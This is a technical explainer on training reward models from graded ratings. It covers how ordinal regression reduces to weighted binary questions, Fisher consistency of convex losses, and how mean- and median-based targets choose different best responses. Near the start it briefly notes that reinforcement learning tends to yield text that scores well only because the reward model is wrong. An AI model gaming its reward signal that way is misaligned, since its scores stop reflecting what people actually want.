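# Training reward models on graded ratings: when reducing ordinal regression to binary classification recovers the best-rated response

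## Ratings, reward models and what a consistent loss guarantees

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how good people would find the response. Developers train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, although people can usually judge an answer once they see it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first widely used chat assistants, a developer collects these judgements, fits a reward model to them, and then uses its scores in place of further human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual construction, which replaces the output layer of a pretrained language model with a small prediction head that turns the network's internal representation of the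 text into one number.

The simpler use of the score is choosing among candidates. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling adds a step, fine-tuning the language model on the winners. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that happens to share the survey's title, reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. The other use is reinforcement learning proper, where training shifts the language model's weights towards responses with higher scores. Left alone, this tends to produce text that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it, so developers maximise

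expected score − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the constant τ sets how much a departure from the starting model costs.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so cubing every score leaves the chosen response unchanged. The penalised objective also depends on the size of the gaps, because a gap of two points can offset twice as much divergence as a gap of one. Finding the response that people rate highest depends only on order, so a useful guarantee has to cover at least the order of the scores.

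### Comparisons and ratings

Reward models are trained on three forms of human judgement. One is the pairwise preference, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most reward models learn from such data through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), of the difference t between their scores. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores affect the fit, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one response is better than another without showing that either is good, and Lambert notes that the chosen response in preference data is often only the least bad of those available.

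A graded comparison records which of two responses is better and by how much. For instance, the scale in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Most developers discard the grade before training and keep only which response was better.

A graded rating scores one response on its own. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. Graded ratings are easy to confuse with graded comparisons because both are often integers from 1 to 5, but a 5 on a comparison scale can mean "B is much better than A", which doesn't show whether B is good. Ratings are used less often than comparisons as a training signal, and many developers keep them as metadata or convert them into pairs. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset,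 pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Some developers train on the ratings directly. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) drew 186,000 labelled responses from logs of real conversations. A language model classified the reaction in each user's next message into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral level, numbered the other four from 1 to 4, and trained a reward model to make three yes-or-no predictions about each response: whether its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The training data contained no pairs. The guarantees discussed here concern this kind of training, and the theory behind it predates language models.

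### Predicting a rating is one task, choosing a response another

Ordinal regression is the prediction of a label from an ordered scale, such as a movie rating or a grade of disease severity. The order matters because predicting "mild" for a severe case is a smaller mistake than predicting "absent". The distances between neighbouring labels, however, may have no meaning.

Raters disagree, so a response has a distribution of ratings rather than one true rating. A share p₁ of raters would give the response a 1, a share p₂ would give it a 2, and so on up to K. This is the conditional distribution of ratings given a particular prompt and response. Much of the mathematics is easier with the cumulative shares, where u_k is the share of raters who would give a rating of k or lower.

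Most ordinal regression models give each response a score s and divide the line of possible scores at K−1 thresholds. In the ordered logit model, the most common version, u_k is the logistic function of threshold k minus s. If the highest of four thresholds is 1, for example, a response with score 1 gets the top rating from half of its raters, and one with score 2 gets it from about 73%. These thresholds are called shared because they are the same for every response. A model with free thresholds instead outputs K−1 separate values for each response, which only have to be in the right order. The free version is far more flexible, and most of the proofs concern it.

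All these models are meant to predict a response's rating. In *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, the main theoretical treatment, Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017) distinguish this goal from ranking, where only the relative order of items counts. A model that predicts each true rating plus one gets every label wrong but has no ranking loss, because the order is still correct.

The reverse failure matters more for reward models. Suppose 4 is the best single-number prediction for each of two responses. A model that predicts 4 for both is optimal for ordinal regression but doesn't rank one above the other, though raters might clearly favour one. With 16 candidates and a five-point scale, some candidates must share a label. Best-of-N therefore needs finer information than a correct label, which a theorem about correct labels does not automatically guarantee.

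### Target losses, surrogate losses and Fisher consistency

A loss is a number that measures how bad a predicted rating is, given the true rating. The target loss is the one we actually care about. In ordinal regression it is usually absolute error, so predicting 3 when the true rating is 5 gives a loss of 2. Other choices are squared error and zero-one error, which is 1 for any wrong label, however close. A model's risk is its average loss over the whole population of responses and raters, and its excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk any model could achieve.

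Target losses of this kind are hard to minimise. The predicted label changes only when the model's output crosses a threshold, so the slope of the loss is zero wherever it exists, and gradient descent cannot use it to improve the model. Pedregosa and colleagues note that the exact problem can also be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known for it. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother and usually convex (bowl-shaped) function, and hope that a model that does well on the surrogate also does well on the target.

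A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent for a target loss if, for every distribution of responses and ratings, any function that minimizes the surrogate risk also minimizes the target risk. Both minima are taken over all functions. Since an arbitrary function can take any value at one response regardless of its values at the others, the problem splits into a separate problem for each response. It is then enough to check that, for each distribution of ratings, the surrogate's best output is also a best output for the target. The problem no longer splits this way when all responses must share one set of thresholds.

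The case of two ratings shows the mechanism. Suppose raters give either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and let η be the share who would give a thumbs-up to a particular response. The model outputs a real number f and predicts thumbs-up when f is positive. The target loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the best prediction is whatever the majority would say: f should be positive when η exceeds one half and negative when it falls below. As surrogate, take the logistic loss, which charges log(1 + e^(−f)) for a thumbs-up and log(1 + e^f) for a thumbs-down. The expected loss for this response is

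η log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(f) = η, where σ is the logistic function, so f = log(η/(1 − η)). The ideal output is about 0.85 for a response that 70% of raters like and about −0.85 for one that 30% like. The sign always matches the majority view, so the logistic loss is Fisher consistent for the error rate.

### The condition on a convex binary loss

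Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) that a convex loss φ is consistent for the error rate if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. Here φ(f) is the loss on a thumbs-up and φ(−f) is the loss on a thumbs-down. They call such losses "classification-calibrated". The condition is still the standard one, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) restates it as a starting point.

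One direction has a short proof. The expected loss is ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f), and its slope at f = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and a majority likes the response, this slope is negative. Because the expected loss is convex, its minimum is then at a positive f, which is the correct sign. If only a minority likes the response, the slope is positive and the minimum is at a negative f.

Differentiability at zero matters because a loss with a kink there can fail to separate responses that raters like at different rates. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2f) for f up to zero and e^(−f) beyond it. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but its slope is −2 just left of zero and −1 just right of it. As a result, the expected loss is smallest at exactly f = 0 for every η between one third and two thirds. A response that 40% of raters like therefore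 gets the same output as one that 60% like, however much data is available. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − f), also has a kink, but at f = 1, so it meets the differentiability condition.

Training never finds a perfect minimiser, so consistency would be of limited use if it applied only to perfect minimisers. Bartlett and colleagues also derived bounds on excess error in terms of excess surrogate risk. The hinge and exponential losses are both consistent, but the hinge loss gives a much tighter guarantee near the optimum. With the hinge loss, a model within 0.02 of the best possible surrogate risk makes at most 2 percentage points more mistakes than the best possible classifier. With the exponential loss e^(−f), the same 0.02 guarantees only that the extra mistakes stay below about 20 percentage points.

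The hinge loss is poorly suited to choosing between responses, even though it looks better on those numbers and may be better for classification. Its ideal output is +1 whenever a majority likes the response and −1 whenever a majority does not, so a response with 51% approval ties with one that has 99%. The ideal output of the logistic loss increases steadily with the approval rate η, so it ranks the 99% response first. Both losses satisfy the same condition and are Fisher consistent, but Fisher consistency does not guarantee that a loss ranks responses by approval rate, which best-of-N requires.

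Even for prediction, Fisher consistency rules out only one of the three sources of error that Bartlett and colleagues list, which is replacing the target with a surrogate. The other two are too little data and a class of functions too narrow to contain a good model.

### Other properties that go by the name "consistent"

Papers on ratings and reward models also use "consistent" in at least three other senses, and a reader who searches for "consistent ordinal regression" will find those first.

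*Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka, 2019) defines a model as rank consistent if its yes-or-no answers do not contradict each other. Its networks estimate a person's age from a photograph by answering one question per year of age. Earlier networks of this type could put someone above 30 and below 20 at once. Cao and colleagues gave all the questions the same weights and let them differ only in a constant. They proved that, with this design, the constants that minimise the training loss are in the right order. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) achieves the same without shared weights. Rank consistency is worth having, but it only means that a model's answers agree with each other. A model that returned the same ordered outputs for every response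 would be rank consistent but could not identify the best response.

Order consistency, from Sun, Shen and Ton's *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), is closer to the concerns of reward modelling. They argue that a reward model need not recover the true reward, only some increasing transformation of it, because its purpose is to identify the good response. That is enough for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, where stretching the scores changes the balance between score and penalty. The definition also assumes that a true reward exists. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has one fixed utility and that annotators differ from it only by a personal bias.

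Asymptotic consistency concerns whether a trained model converges as the number of examples tends to infinity. Pedregosa and colleagues set it apart from their own subject. Sun and colleagues prove a result of this type for Bradley–Terry reward models built from neural networks, assuming the true reward is sufficiently smooth. A Fisher consistent loss does not by itself ensure convergence, because the network may be too small or the optimiser may get stuck. A training procedure can also converge reliably to the minimiser of a surrogate that is wrong for the purpose.

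### Which response is "best-rated"?

All of this assumes we know which response should count as best, which is less obvious than it sounds when many people give ratings. Suppose raters would split over two responses, A and B, as follows.

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 4.4 | 4 |
| B | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 3.2 | 5 |

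All raters think A is good. Just over half love B, and the rest think it is worthless. A has a much higher mean rating, but B has a higher median and a larger share of 5s, the top rating. If we draw one rater for A and another, independently, for B, A gets the higher rating 45% of the time, B gets it 33% of the time, and they tie 22% of the time.

Neither answer is a mistake. The mean treats the labels as quantities, so the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5, but the order of the labels alone does not establish that these steps are equal. In this example, the steps could be quite unequal without changing which response has the higher mean, since B would overtake A only if a 5 counted for more than 13 points. The median and the top-rating share do not require treating the labels as quantities. However, the median can be sensitive to small changes in the ratings. If six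 raters in a hundred switched from 5 to 1, B's median would fall from 5 to 1, while its mean would drop by only about a quarter of a point.

The target loss determines which summary of the ratings a model is trained to predict, often without anyone having chosen it. For squared error, the best prediction is the mean. For absolute error, the usual target in ordinal regression, Pedregosa and colleagues show that the best prediction is one plus the number of thresholds k at which u_k is below one half, which is the median. For A, the cumulative shares at the four thresholds are 0, 0, 0 and 0.6. Three are below one half, so the best prediction is 4. For B, all four are 0.45, so the best prediction is 5. If a model minimised absolute error perfectly and its predicted ratings decided between candidates, it would return B, which 45% of people consider worthless.

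Peng and colleagues instead score a response as 1 plus the sum of the predicted probabilities that its label exceeds each threshold, which equals the expected label. In the five-point example, this gives 4.4 for A and 3.2 for B, so A wins. They recommend ordinal regression partly because it does not assume equal intervals between labels. That is true of the training loss, but the final score does assume equal intervals. The assumption is a little awkward for their data, because the step from 2 to 3 skips the neutral category they removed but still counts for one point like the others.

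So two developers could train on the same ratings with the same yes-or-no questions and the same consistent loss, read the outputs in two reasonable ways, and choose different responses. A proof of Fisher consistency relates a surrogate loss to one particular target, so we need to know which target it covers before we can tell what it implies about the choice of a response.

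## How one rating becomes several binary examples, and what the cost bound proves

Bartlett and colleagues' condition covers labels with two values, but a rating on a five-point scale has five. A reduction can bridge this gap by turning one learning problem into another, so that a good solution to the new problem yields a good solution to the old one. Li and Lin (2006), in *Ordinal Regression by Extended Binary Classification*, reduce predicting a rating to answering a set of yes-or-no questions and prove a bound on the rating error that wrong answers can cause.

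### A table of costs

The method starts from the target loss, written as a cost matrix whose entry C(y, k) is the cost of predicting rating k for a response whose true rating is y. Each true rating has its own row, and a correct prediction has zero cost. Li and Lin assume that every row is V-shaped, meaning that the cost never falls as the prediction moves further from the true rating. Some of their results also require each row to be convex, meaning that the change in cost from k to k+1 never gets smaller as k increases.

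For a true rating of 4 on a five-point scale, absolute error gives the row 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 and squared error gives 9, 4, 1, 0, 1. Both rows are convex. Zero-one error gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, which is V-shaped but not convex, because an error of three points has the same cost as an error of one. Developers can also write their own rows. In the lecture slides *From Ordinal Ranking to Binary Classification*, Lin (2010) suggests 1, 0, 2, 10, 15 for a film that a viewer would rate 2. The high costs at the top of the scale represent the customer loyalty a company loses by recommending a film the viewer dislikes.

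### One rated example becomes four

Suppose an annotator gives a response 4 out of 5. The reduction makes four copies of the response, one for each question "is the rating above k?", and labels them yes, yes, yes and no. Each of these extended examples also gets a weight,

w(y, k) = |C(y, k) − C(y, k+1)|,

which is the difference in cost between the two neighbouring ratings that the question separates. For a rating of 4, the weights are as follows.

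| | Above 1? | Above 2? | Above 3? | Above 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weight under absolute error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight under squared error | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight under zero-one error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A single binary classifier then learns from the extended examples of all the rated responses. It takes a response x and a number k and returns a real number f(x, k), where a positive value means yes. The penalty for misclassifying an extended example is that example's weight. The predicted rating of a new response is one plus the number of yes answers.

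Under absolute error, all the weights equal 1, so a developer who copies the examples without considering weights has implicitly chosen absolute error as the target. In *Improving Ranking Performance with Cost-sensitive Ordinal Classification via Regression*, Ruan, Lin and Tsai (2013) point this out about several existing methods.

The choice of weights matters most when raters disagree. For example, 45% of raters would give response B a 1 and 55% would give it a 5. With equal weights, the best answer to every question is yes, so the predicted rating is 5, B's median. With squared-error weights, a rating of 1 has a weight of 7 on the question "above 4?" and a rating of 5 has a weight of 1, so the best answer is no. The best answer to "above 3?" is also no, so the predicted rating drops to 3, the whole number nearest to B's mean rating of 3.2.

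Chu and Keerthi had already seen the effect of such weights, though they didn't describe it in these terms. They developed two versions of support vector ordinal regression, which fits a support vector machine and a set of thresholds together. One version did better on absolute error and the other on zero-one error. Li and Lin explain the difference by showing that each version corresponds to the reduction with the weights for the cost on which it did better.

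### Fitting each question separately

Frank and Hall (2001) used these questions before the reduction existed, in *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification*. They fit a separate classifier to each question to estimate a probability, such as the chance that the rating is above 3. A formula combines these estimates into a probability for each rating. For example, it calculates the probability of a 4 by multiplying the chance that the rating is above 3 by the chance that it is not above 4. The method then predicts the most probable rating.

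Frank and Hall tested this with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 29 datasets. With five levels, their method was significantly more accurate than plain C4.5 on 17 datasets and significantly less accurate on one. They also compared it with the usual reduction to binary problems, which separates each class from all the others and ignores their order. Using the order helped more on longer scales. With three levels, their method was significantly more accurate on 10 datasets and less accurate on seven, while with ten levels it was more accurate on 25 and less accurate on two.

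Li and Lin object that the combining step makes the accuracy of the final prediction hard to analyse. The product in the formula also usually overestimates the share of raters who give a 4, which is the share above 3 minus the share above 4. Suppose 30% of raters give a 1, 10% a 2, 10% a 3, 20% a 4 and 30% a 5. Even with perfect estimates from every classifier, the method predicts 4, although both 1 and 5 are more common.

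Li and Lin made two changes, counting the yes answers and training one joint classifier. The counting matters more for the theory because their bound applies to each example however the answers were produced. The bound therefore also covers classifiers that a developer fits separately and combines by counting.

### Why binary mistakes limit the rating error

The central theorem is that, for any rated example, the cost of the predicted rating is at most the total weight of the wrong answers.

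The proof is easiest when the answers are consistent, so that no yes follows a no. Suppose the true rating is 4 and the classifier answers yes, no, no, no. The predicted rating is 2, and the wrong answers are those to "above 2?" and "above 3?". Under squared error these have weights 3 and 1, which add up to 4, exactly the cost of predicting 2 when the truth is 4. This is no accident, because the intermediate costs cancel:

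[C(4, 2) − C(4, 3)] + [C(4, 3) − C(4, 4)] = C(4, 2) − 0.

The V-shape ensures that no difference in brackets is negative, so each equals its weight. If a row went down and up again on the way to the true rating, the weights would add up to more than the cost. The bound would still hold for consistent answers, but the equality would fail, and the result on excess error below relies on that equality.

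Inconsistent answers need convexity. Li and Lin's argument, turned round to start from the bottom of the scale, goes like this. Let d(k) = C(y, k+1) − C(y, k) be the change in cost when the prediction rises from k to k+1. A classifier that answers no to everything predicts 1. The cost is then C(y, 1), and the wrong answers have the same total weight. Now change some answers to yes. A correct yes removes a mistake and an incorrect yes adds one, and in both cases the total weight of the wrong answers changes by d(k). So

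weight of wrong answers = C(y, 1) + the sum of d(k) over the questions with a yes.

If there are m yes answers, the predicted rating is m + 1, and

cost of the predicted rating = C(y, 1) + d(1) + d(2) + … + d(m).

Both sums have m terms. In a convex row, d(k) never decreases as k increases, so d(1) to d(m) are the m smallest values. The cost therefore cannot exceed the weight of the wrong answers.

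The bound can fail when the cost is not convex, as with zero-one error. Suppose the true rating is again 4, but the answers are yes, no, yes, no. The only mistake is on "above 2?", which has zero weight, so the bound would be 0. Yet the predicted rating is 3, which costs 1. The theorem therefore requires V-shaped rows and either consistent answers or convex rows.

The bound also depends on counting the yes answers. An alternative is to go up the scale and stop at the first no. In Lin's example, an item has a true rating of 5 on an eight-point scale, and the answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes. Two of these are wrong, but they cancel out, so counting gives the correct rating. Stopping at the first no would give a rating of 2, so two wrong answers would produce an error of three points.

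### Thresholds that end up in order

One way to get consistent answers is to compare every score g(x) with the same thresholds θ_k, using the classifier f(x, k) = g(x) − θ_k. The answers are consistent as long as the thresholds are in increasing order. Training could in principle return them in the wrong order, but Li and Lin prove a theorem about when developers don't need an explicit constraint to prevent this.

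The theorem shows that at least one optimal solution has its thresholds in order if the cost rows are convex and training minimises a weighted sum of losses over the extended examples, plus an optional penalty on g. The loss must also never increase as the classifier's output moves in the correct direction, which is true of the logistic and hinge losses.

To see why, suppose the threshold for "above 3?" is higher than the one for "above 4?". Swapping them cannot raise the loss on any response. If the rating is 4, the correct answers are yes and no, and the swap makes both easier. If the rating is 3 or less, both correct answers are no, and a higher threshold makes a no easier. The swap gives the higher threshold to "above 4?", which has at least as much weight as "above 3?" because the row is convex. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a rating of 5. Swapping neighbours until the thresholds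 are in order therefore never makes the solution worse. If the loss strictly decreases over the range of wrong answers and every rating occurs in the training data, then every optimal solution has its thresholds in order.

Cao and colleagues' later result on age estimation is of the same kind. Neither result gives a guarantee for a network whose training stops before the minimum. Li and Lin's theorem also doesn't cover zero-one error, whose rows are not convex. Lin (2008) notes in the doctoral thesis *From Ordinal Ranking to Binary Classification* that Chu and Keerthi's version for zero-one error adds a constraint to keep the thresholds in order.

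### Four copies are not four independent examples

The cost bound holds for one example at a time, but a developer wants to know how the model will do on responses it has not seen. Li and Lin consider drawing a rated response at random, then one of its questions with probability proportional to the question's weight. If the classifier gets a fraction ε of these draws wrong, the expected cost of the predicted ratings is at most cε, where c is the largest value of C(y, 1) + C(y, K) in any row. Under absolute error on a five-point scale, c is 4, so a classifier that gets 5% of the draws wrong predicts ratings that are off by at most 0.2 points on average. Under squared error, c is 16, and the bound on mean squared error at the same 5% error rate is 0.8.

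Estimating ε from training data is a problem because the usual generalisation theorems assume independent examples, and the extended examples are not independent. Ten thousand ratings on a five-point scale yield 40,000 extended examples, but the four copies of each response share the same text and rating, and a rating above 3 is always above 2. If an annotator carelessly gives a 1 to a response that deserves a 5, all four copies have the wrong label.

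Li and Lin avoid this problem by choosing one question at random for each response, which gives 10,000 independent examples. They apply a known bound for support vector machines to these examples. They use a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent random quantities strays from its expected value, to show that the chosen copies give nearly the same error as the full set. The resulting guarantee is the sum of two terms. The first is the average weight, per training response, of the copies that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by only a small margin, multiplied by a constant. This constant is 1 for absolute error and 2 for squared error on a five-point scale. The second term is an allowance for chance, which shrinks roughly as (log N)/√N.

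N is the number of rated responses, not the number of binary examples made from them. Splitting a rating into four binary questions makes training more convenient, but it does not reduce sampling uncertainty as four separate ratings would. The theorem applies to support vector machines with bounded weights, not to fine-tuned language models, although examples made from the same rating are just as dependent when used to fine-tune a language model.

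### From total error to excess error

Even the best possible classifier makes many mistakes when raters disagree. For response B, answering yes to all four questions minimizes expected absolute error, but 45% of raters disagree with each yes. The expected weight of the wrong answers is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, so the cost bound guarantees only that the predicted rating is off by at most 1.8 points on average. No prediction has a lower average error for this response. A more useful guarantee would compare the classifier with the best possible one.

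In their later journal article, *Reduction from cost-sensitive ordinal ranking to weighted binary classification*, Lin and Li (2012) state that the bound also holds for regret, which is the error in excess of the lowest achievable. The excess cost of the predicted ratings is at most the excess weighted error of the binary classifier. If a classifier's weighted error is within 0.05 of the lowest achievable, the cost of its predicted ratings is also within 0.05 of the lowest achievable, however noisy the raters are.

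*Combining Ordinal Preferences by Boosting* (Lin and Li, 2009), an earlier workshop paper, gives the exact conditions, which also appear in Lin's thesis and are the same as those for the cost bound. Every cost row must be V-shaped, and either the classifier's answers must be consistent or every row must be convex. The costs may differ from one example to the next, so a developer could penalise errors on medical questions more heavily than errors on small talk.

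The proof runs the reduction backwards. Take the best possible predictor of ratings, r\*, and turn it into a binary classifier that answers yes to "above k?" whenever r\* predicts a rating above k. These answers are consistent, so by the equality above their weighted error is exactly the cost of r\*. The best possible binary classifier, g\*, does at least as well, and so its error is no higher than the cost of r\*. For the classifier g that training actually produced, the cost bound says that its predicted ratings r cost no more than its own binary error. Subtracting gives

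cost(r) − cost(r\*) ≤ error(g) − error(g\*).

Without convex rows, this inequality can be true but useless. Under zero-one error, a rating of 1 for response B puts weight only on "above 1?", with the answer no, and a rating of 5 puts weight only on "above 4?", with the answer yes. The best binary classifier gives both of these answers and has zero error. Counting its yes answers then gives a rating of 2, 3 or 4, which no rater gave. A classifier restricted to consistent answers avoids this, but its excess binary error for this response is at least 0.45, so the inequality cannot show that it has found the best rating even when it has.

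Lin and Li rule out such cases by requiring that the expected costs of the possible predictions, averaged over raters, also be V-shaped. For response B under zero-one error, the expected costs of predicting 1 to 5 are 0.55, 1, 1, 1 and 0.45, which are not V-shaped. Convex rows always meet the condition, because an average of convex rows is convex. When the cost rows and these averages are all V-shaped, Lin proves that an efficient learning algorithm exists for predicting ratings exactly when one exists for the corresponding binary problem.

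### Tests on numerical data cut into levels

Li and Lin tested the reduction on eight benchmark datasets that Chu and Keerthi had used, including house prices in Boston and California. The labels come from dividing a numerical quantity into ten levels. Li and Lin averaged the absolute error over 20 trials and compared their results with Chu and Keerthi's published results for support vector ordinal regression.

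The reduction with a standard support vector machine had the lower average error on five of the eight datasets. On the census data, for instance, it was off by 1.14 levels on average, against 1.21 for Chu and Keerthi's method. Most of this advantage came from using a different kernel, the function with which a support vector machine measures how similar two examples are. When Li and Lin ran Chu and Keerthi's method with the kernel they had used for the reduction, the errors were almost identical. The reduction still trained much faster on the four largest datasets, mainly because it could use existing software that had been optimised for years.

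These results are good evidence that the reduction is practical and loses no accuracy compared with a purpose-built method, but weak evidence about human ratings, because no annotator chose the labels. Frank and Hall built their datasets the same way because, they said, they lacked benchmarks with naturally ordinal labels.

### Wrong answers, training losses and ties

In all these theorems, a classifier's error is measured by the weight of its wrong answers. Reward model training instead minimises a convex loss, such as the logistic loss. The reduction does not establish whether minimising that loss also minimises the weight of the wrong answers, and this is harder to determine when every answer has to come from one score and a shared set of thresholds.

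The theorems also cover only the predicted rating, and several candidates can receive the same one. Ruan and colleagues, who work on ordering web search results, note that such ties make the counting rule unpopular in practice. Tied responses can have very different mean ratings. Suppose 51% of raters would give response C a 4 and the rest a 5, while 51% would give response D a 4 and the rest a 1. Under absolute error, the best answers to the binary questions are yes, yes, yes, no for both responses. A classifier with no excess error therefore predicts 4 for both, although their mean ratings are 4.49 and 2.53, and the regret bound holds whichever one best-of-N returns.

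## Proofs for convex losses when every threshold is fitted freely

Pedregosa and colleagues connect a convex training loss to the rating error, which Li and Lin's reduction does not do. They prove that, for most of the losses in common use, a model with the lowest possible expected loss also has the lowest possible rating error, provided the model can give every response its own thresholds.

Such a model outputs K−1 numbers for each response, α₁ to α_{K−1}, in increasing order. A positive α_k means the predicted rating is at most k, and a negative α_k means it is above k. This sign convention is the opposite of the one for Li and Lin's f(x, k), and we use it so that α_k should rise with u_k, the share of raters who would give k or lower. The predicted rating is still one plus the number of "above" answers, which are now the negative outputs.

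Neural networks of this kind are easy to build. In OR-CNN, which *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) adapts to grade vocal fold injuries, a single network encodes the input, and a separate output layer for each threshold predicts whether the rating exceeds it. The training loss is the sum of the K−1 logistic losses.

### Absolute error, one threshold at a time

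When the answers are in order, the absolute error of the predicted rating equals the number of wrong answers. At threshold k, the answer "above k" is wrong for a share u_k of raters, and "at most k" is wrong for the remaining 1 − u_k. The expected absolute error for one response is therefore

the sum of u_k over thresholds with a negative output + the sum of 1 − u_k over the other thresholds.

Each term depends on only one answer, so the best answer at every threshold is the majority's, and α_k should have the same sign as 2u_k − 1. These answers are always consistent, because u_k cannot fall as k rises. Counting them gives the median rating. If u_k is exactly one half, both answers are equally good.

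An output with the wrong sign raises the expected error by the difference between u_k and 1 − u_k, so

label regret = the sum of |2u_k − 1| over thresholds where the sign is wrong,

where label regret is the expected absolute error in excess of the lowest achievable. For response B, which 45% of raters would give a 1 and 55% a 5, every u_k is 0.45 and each wrong sign adds 0.1. A model that labels B a 1 instead of a 5 has all four signs wrong, yet its label regret is only 0.4 points, because its expected error is 2.2 instead of 1.8.

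### Replacing each error with a convex loss

The all-threshold loss replaces each of these zero-or-one errors with a convex binary loss φ. For a response rated y, it adds up φ(−α_k) over the thresholds below y and φ(α_k) over the rest. Averaged over raters, this becomes

expected loss = the sum over k of [u_k φ(α_k) + (1 − u_k) φ(−α_k)].

Each bracket is the expected loss of the thumbs-up/thumbs-down problem, with u_k in place of the approval rate η. The rating problem splits into K−1 binary problems that Bartlett and colleagues' theory covers.

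Pedregosa and colleagues show that the requirement that the outputs be in order does not raise the lowest expected loss if φ(t) − φ(−t) never increases with t, which is true of the hinge, squared hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses. Going from threshold k to k+1 moves the raters who gave k+1 from the "above" side to the "at most" side. For an output t, this changes the expected loss by p_{k+1} × (φ(t) − φ(−t)), where p_{k+1} is the share of those raters. The change is at least as favourable for a large t as for a small one, so the best output at threshold k+1 never needs to be smaller than the best at threshold k.

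This describes an ideal fit, but classifiers trained separately on limited data can still contradict each other. *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression* (2026) notes this problem for its 11 classifiers, which cover 12 ordered bins.

The main theorem is that, for a convex φ, the all-threshold loss is Fisher consistent for absolute error if and only if φ is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. This is the same condition as for two ratings. If φ meets it, each output has the same sign as 2u_k − 1, and the predicted rating is the median. The condition is also necessary because, when raters are divided almost equally between the top two ratings, they disagree only about the last threshold, and a loss that fails on binary labels fails there too.

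A loss with a kink at zero can fail to determine a rating for response B. Under Bartlett and colleagues' example of such a loss, all four of B's outputs are exactly zero, even with unlimited data, because 0.45 lies between one third and two thirds. An arbitrary convention then determines the predicted rating, which is 1 if zero counts as "at most k" and 5 if it counts as "above k".

### How much of the rating distribution survives

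The sign of each output is the same for all the consistent losses, but how much we can learn from its size depends on the loss. The best outputs for each φ come from binary classification, where *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) derived them for the five losses above.

The hinge loss keeps only the sign, as it does for two ratings. Response B gets −1 at all four thresholds, the same as a response that every rater gives a 5. Zhang regards this as a significant disadvantage of support vector machines whenever the classes overlap, because the output doesn't reliably indicate how confident a prediction is.

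For the logistic loss, the best output is the log-odds log(u_k/(1 − u_k)), which is −0.20 at each of B's thresholds. Applying the logistic function to −0.20 recovers u_k = 0.45, and the differences between successive u_k are the shares of raters who give each rating: 45%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 55%. The outputs therefore determine the whole rating distribution, although the theorem about absolute error concerns only the median. The same is true for the exponential loss, whose best output is half the log-odds, and for the squared and squared hinge losses, whose best output is 2u_k − 1.

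The log-odds can be infinite when raters agree. Nobody gives response A less than a 4, so its first three outputs should be minus infinity, which no network can produce. Zhang makes this general point about probabilities near 0 or 1, and favours the squared hinge loss and a variant of it partly because their best outputs stay between −1 and 1. The problem is probably mild for a reward model, since an output of −7 already corresponds to a share below 0.1%.

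Recovering the distribution also requires a model that can represent it. *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) shows that separate logistic models for "k or less" against "more than k", constrained to give valid probabilities, can represent the same distributions as an ordinary softmax classifier, which ignores the order of the labels. The consistency proofs require this flexibility, but because of it, the model makes no use of the tendency of ratings to cluster around one value.

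### Ordered logit and plain regression

Ordered logit models the ratings as random draws. With free thresholds, the logistic function of α_k is the model's estimate of u_k, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives the observed rating. The expected loss is lowest when every estimate is correct, so the best outputs are again the log-odds of u_k, and the loss is consistent for absolute error. Pedregosa and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex. In the background to their work on reward models, Afsharrad and colleagues describe both this probabilistic approach and the alternative of penalising threshold violations directly.

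A developer can replace the logistic function with another link function, which turns an output into a probability. Consistency requires the output to be positive when u_k is above one half and negative when u_k is below it, so any increasing link that equals one half at zero works, including the Gaussian link used in ordered probit. The complementary log-log link, 1 − exp(−e^t), fails because it equals about 0.63 at zero. If 60% of raters gave a 3 or less, the best output at that threshold would be slightly negative, and the counting rule would treat the rating as above 3. The estimate of u_k would still be right, so a developer could avoid the mistake by comparing the estimate with one half instead of comparing the output with zero.

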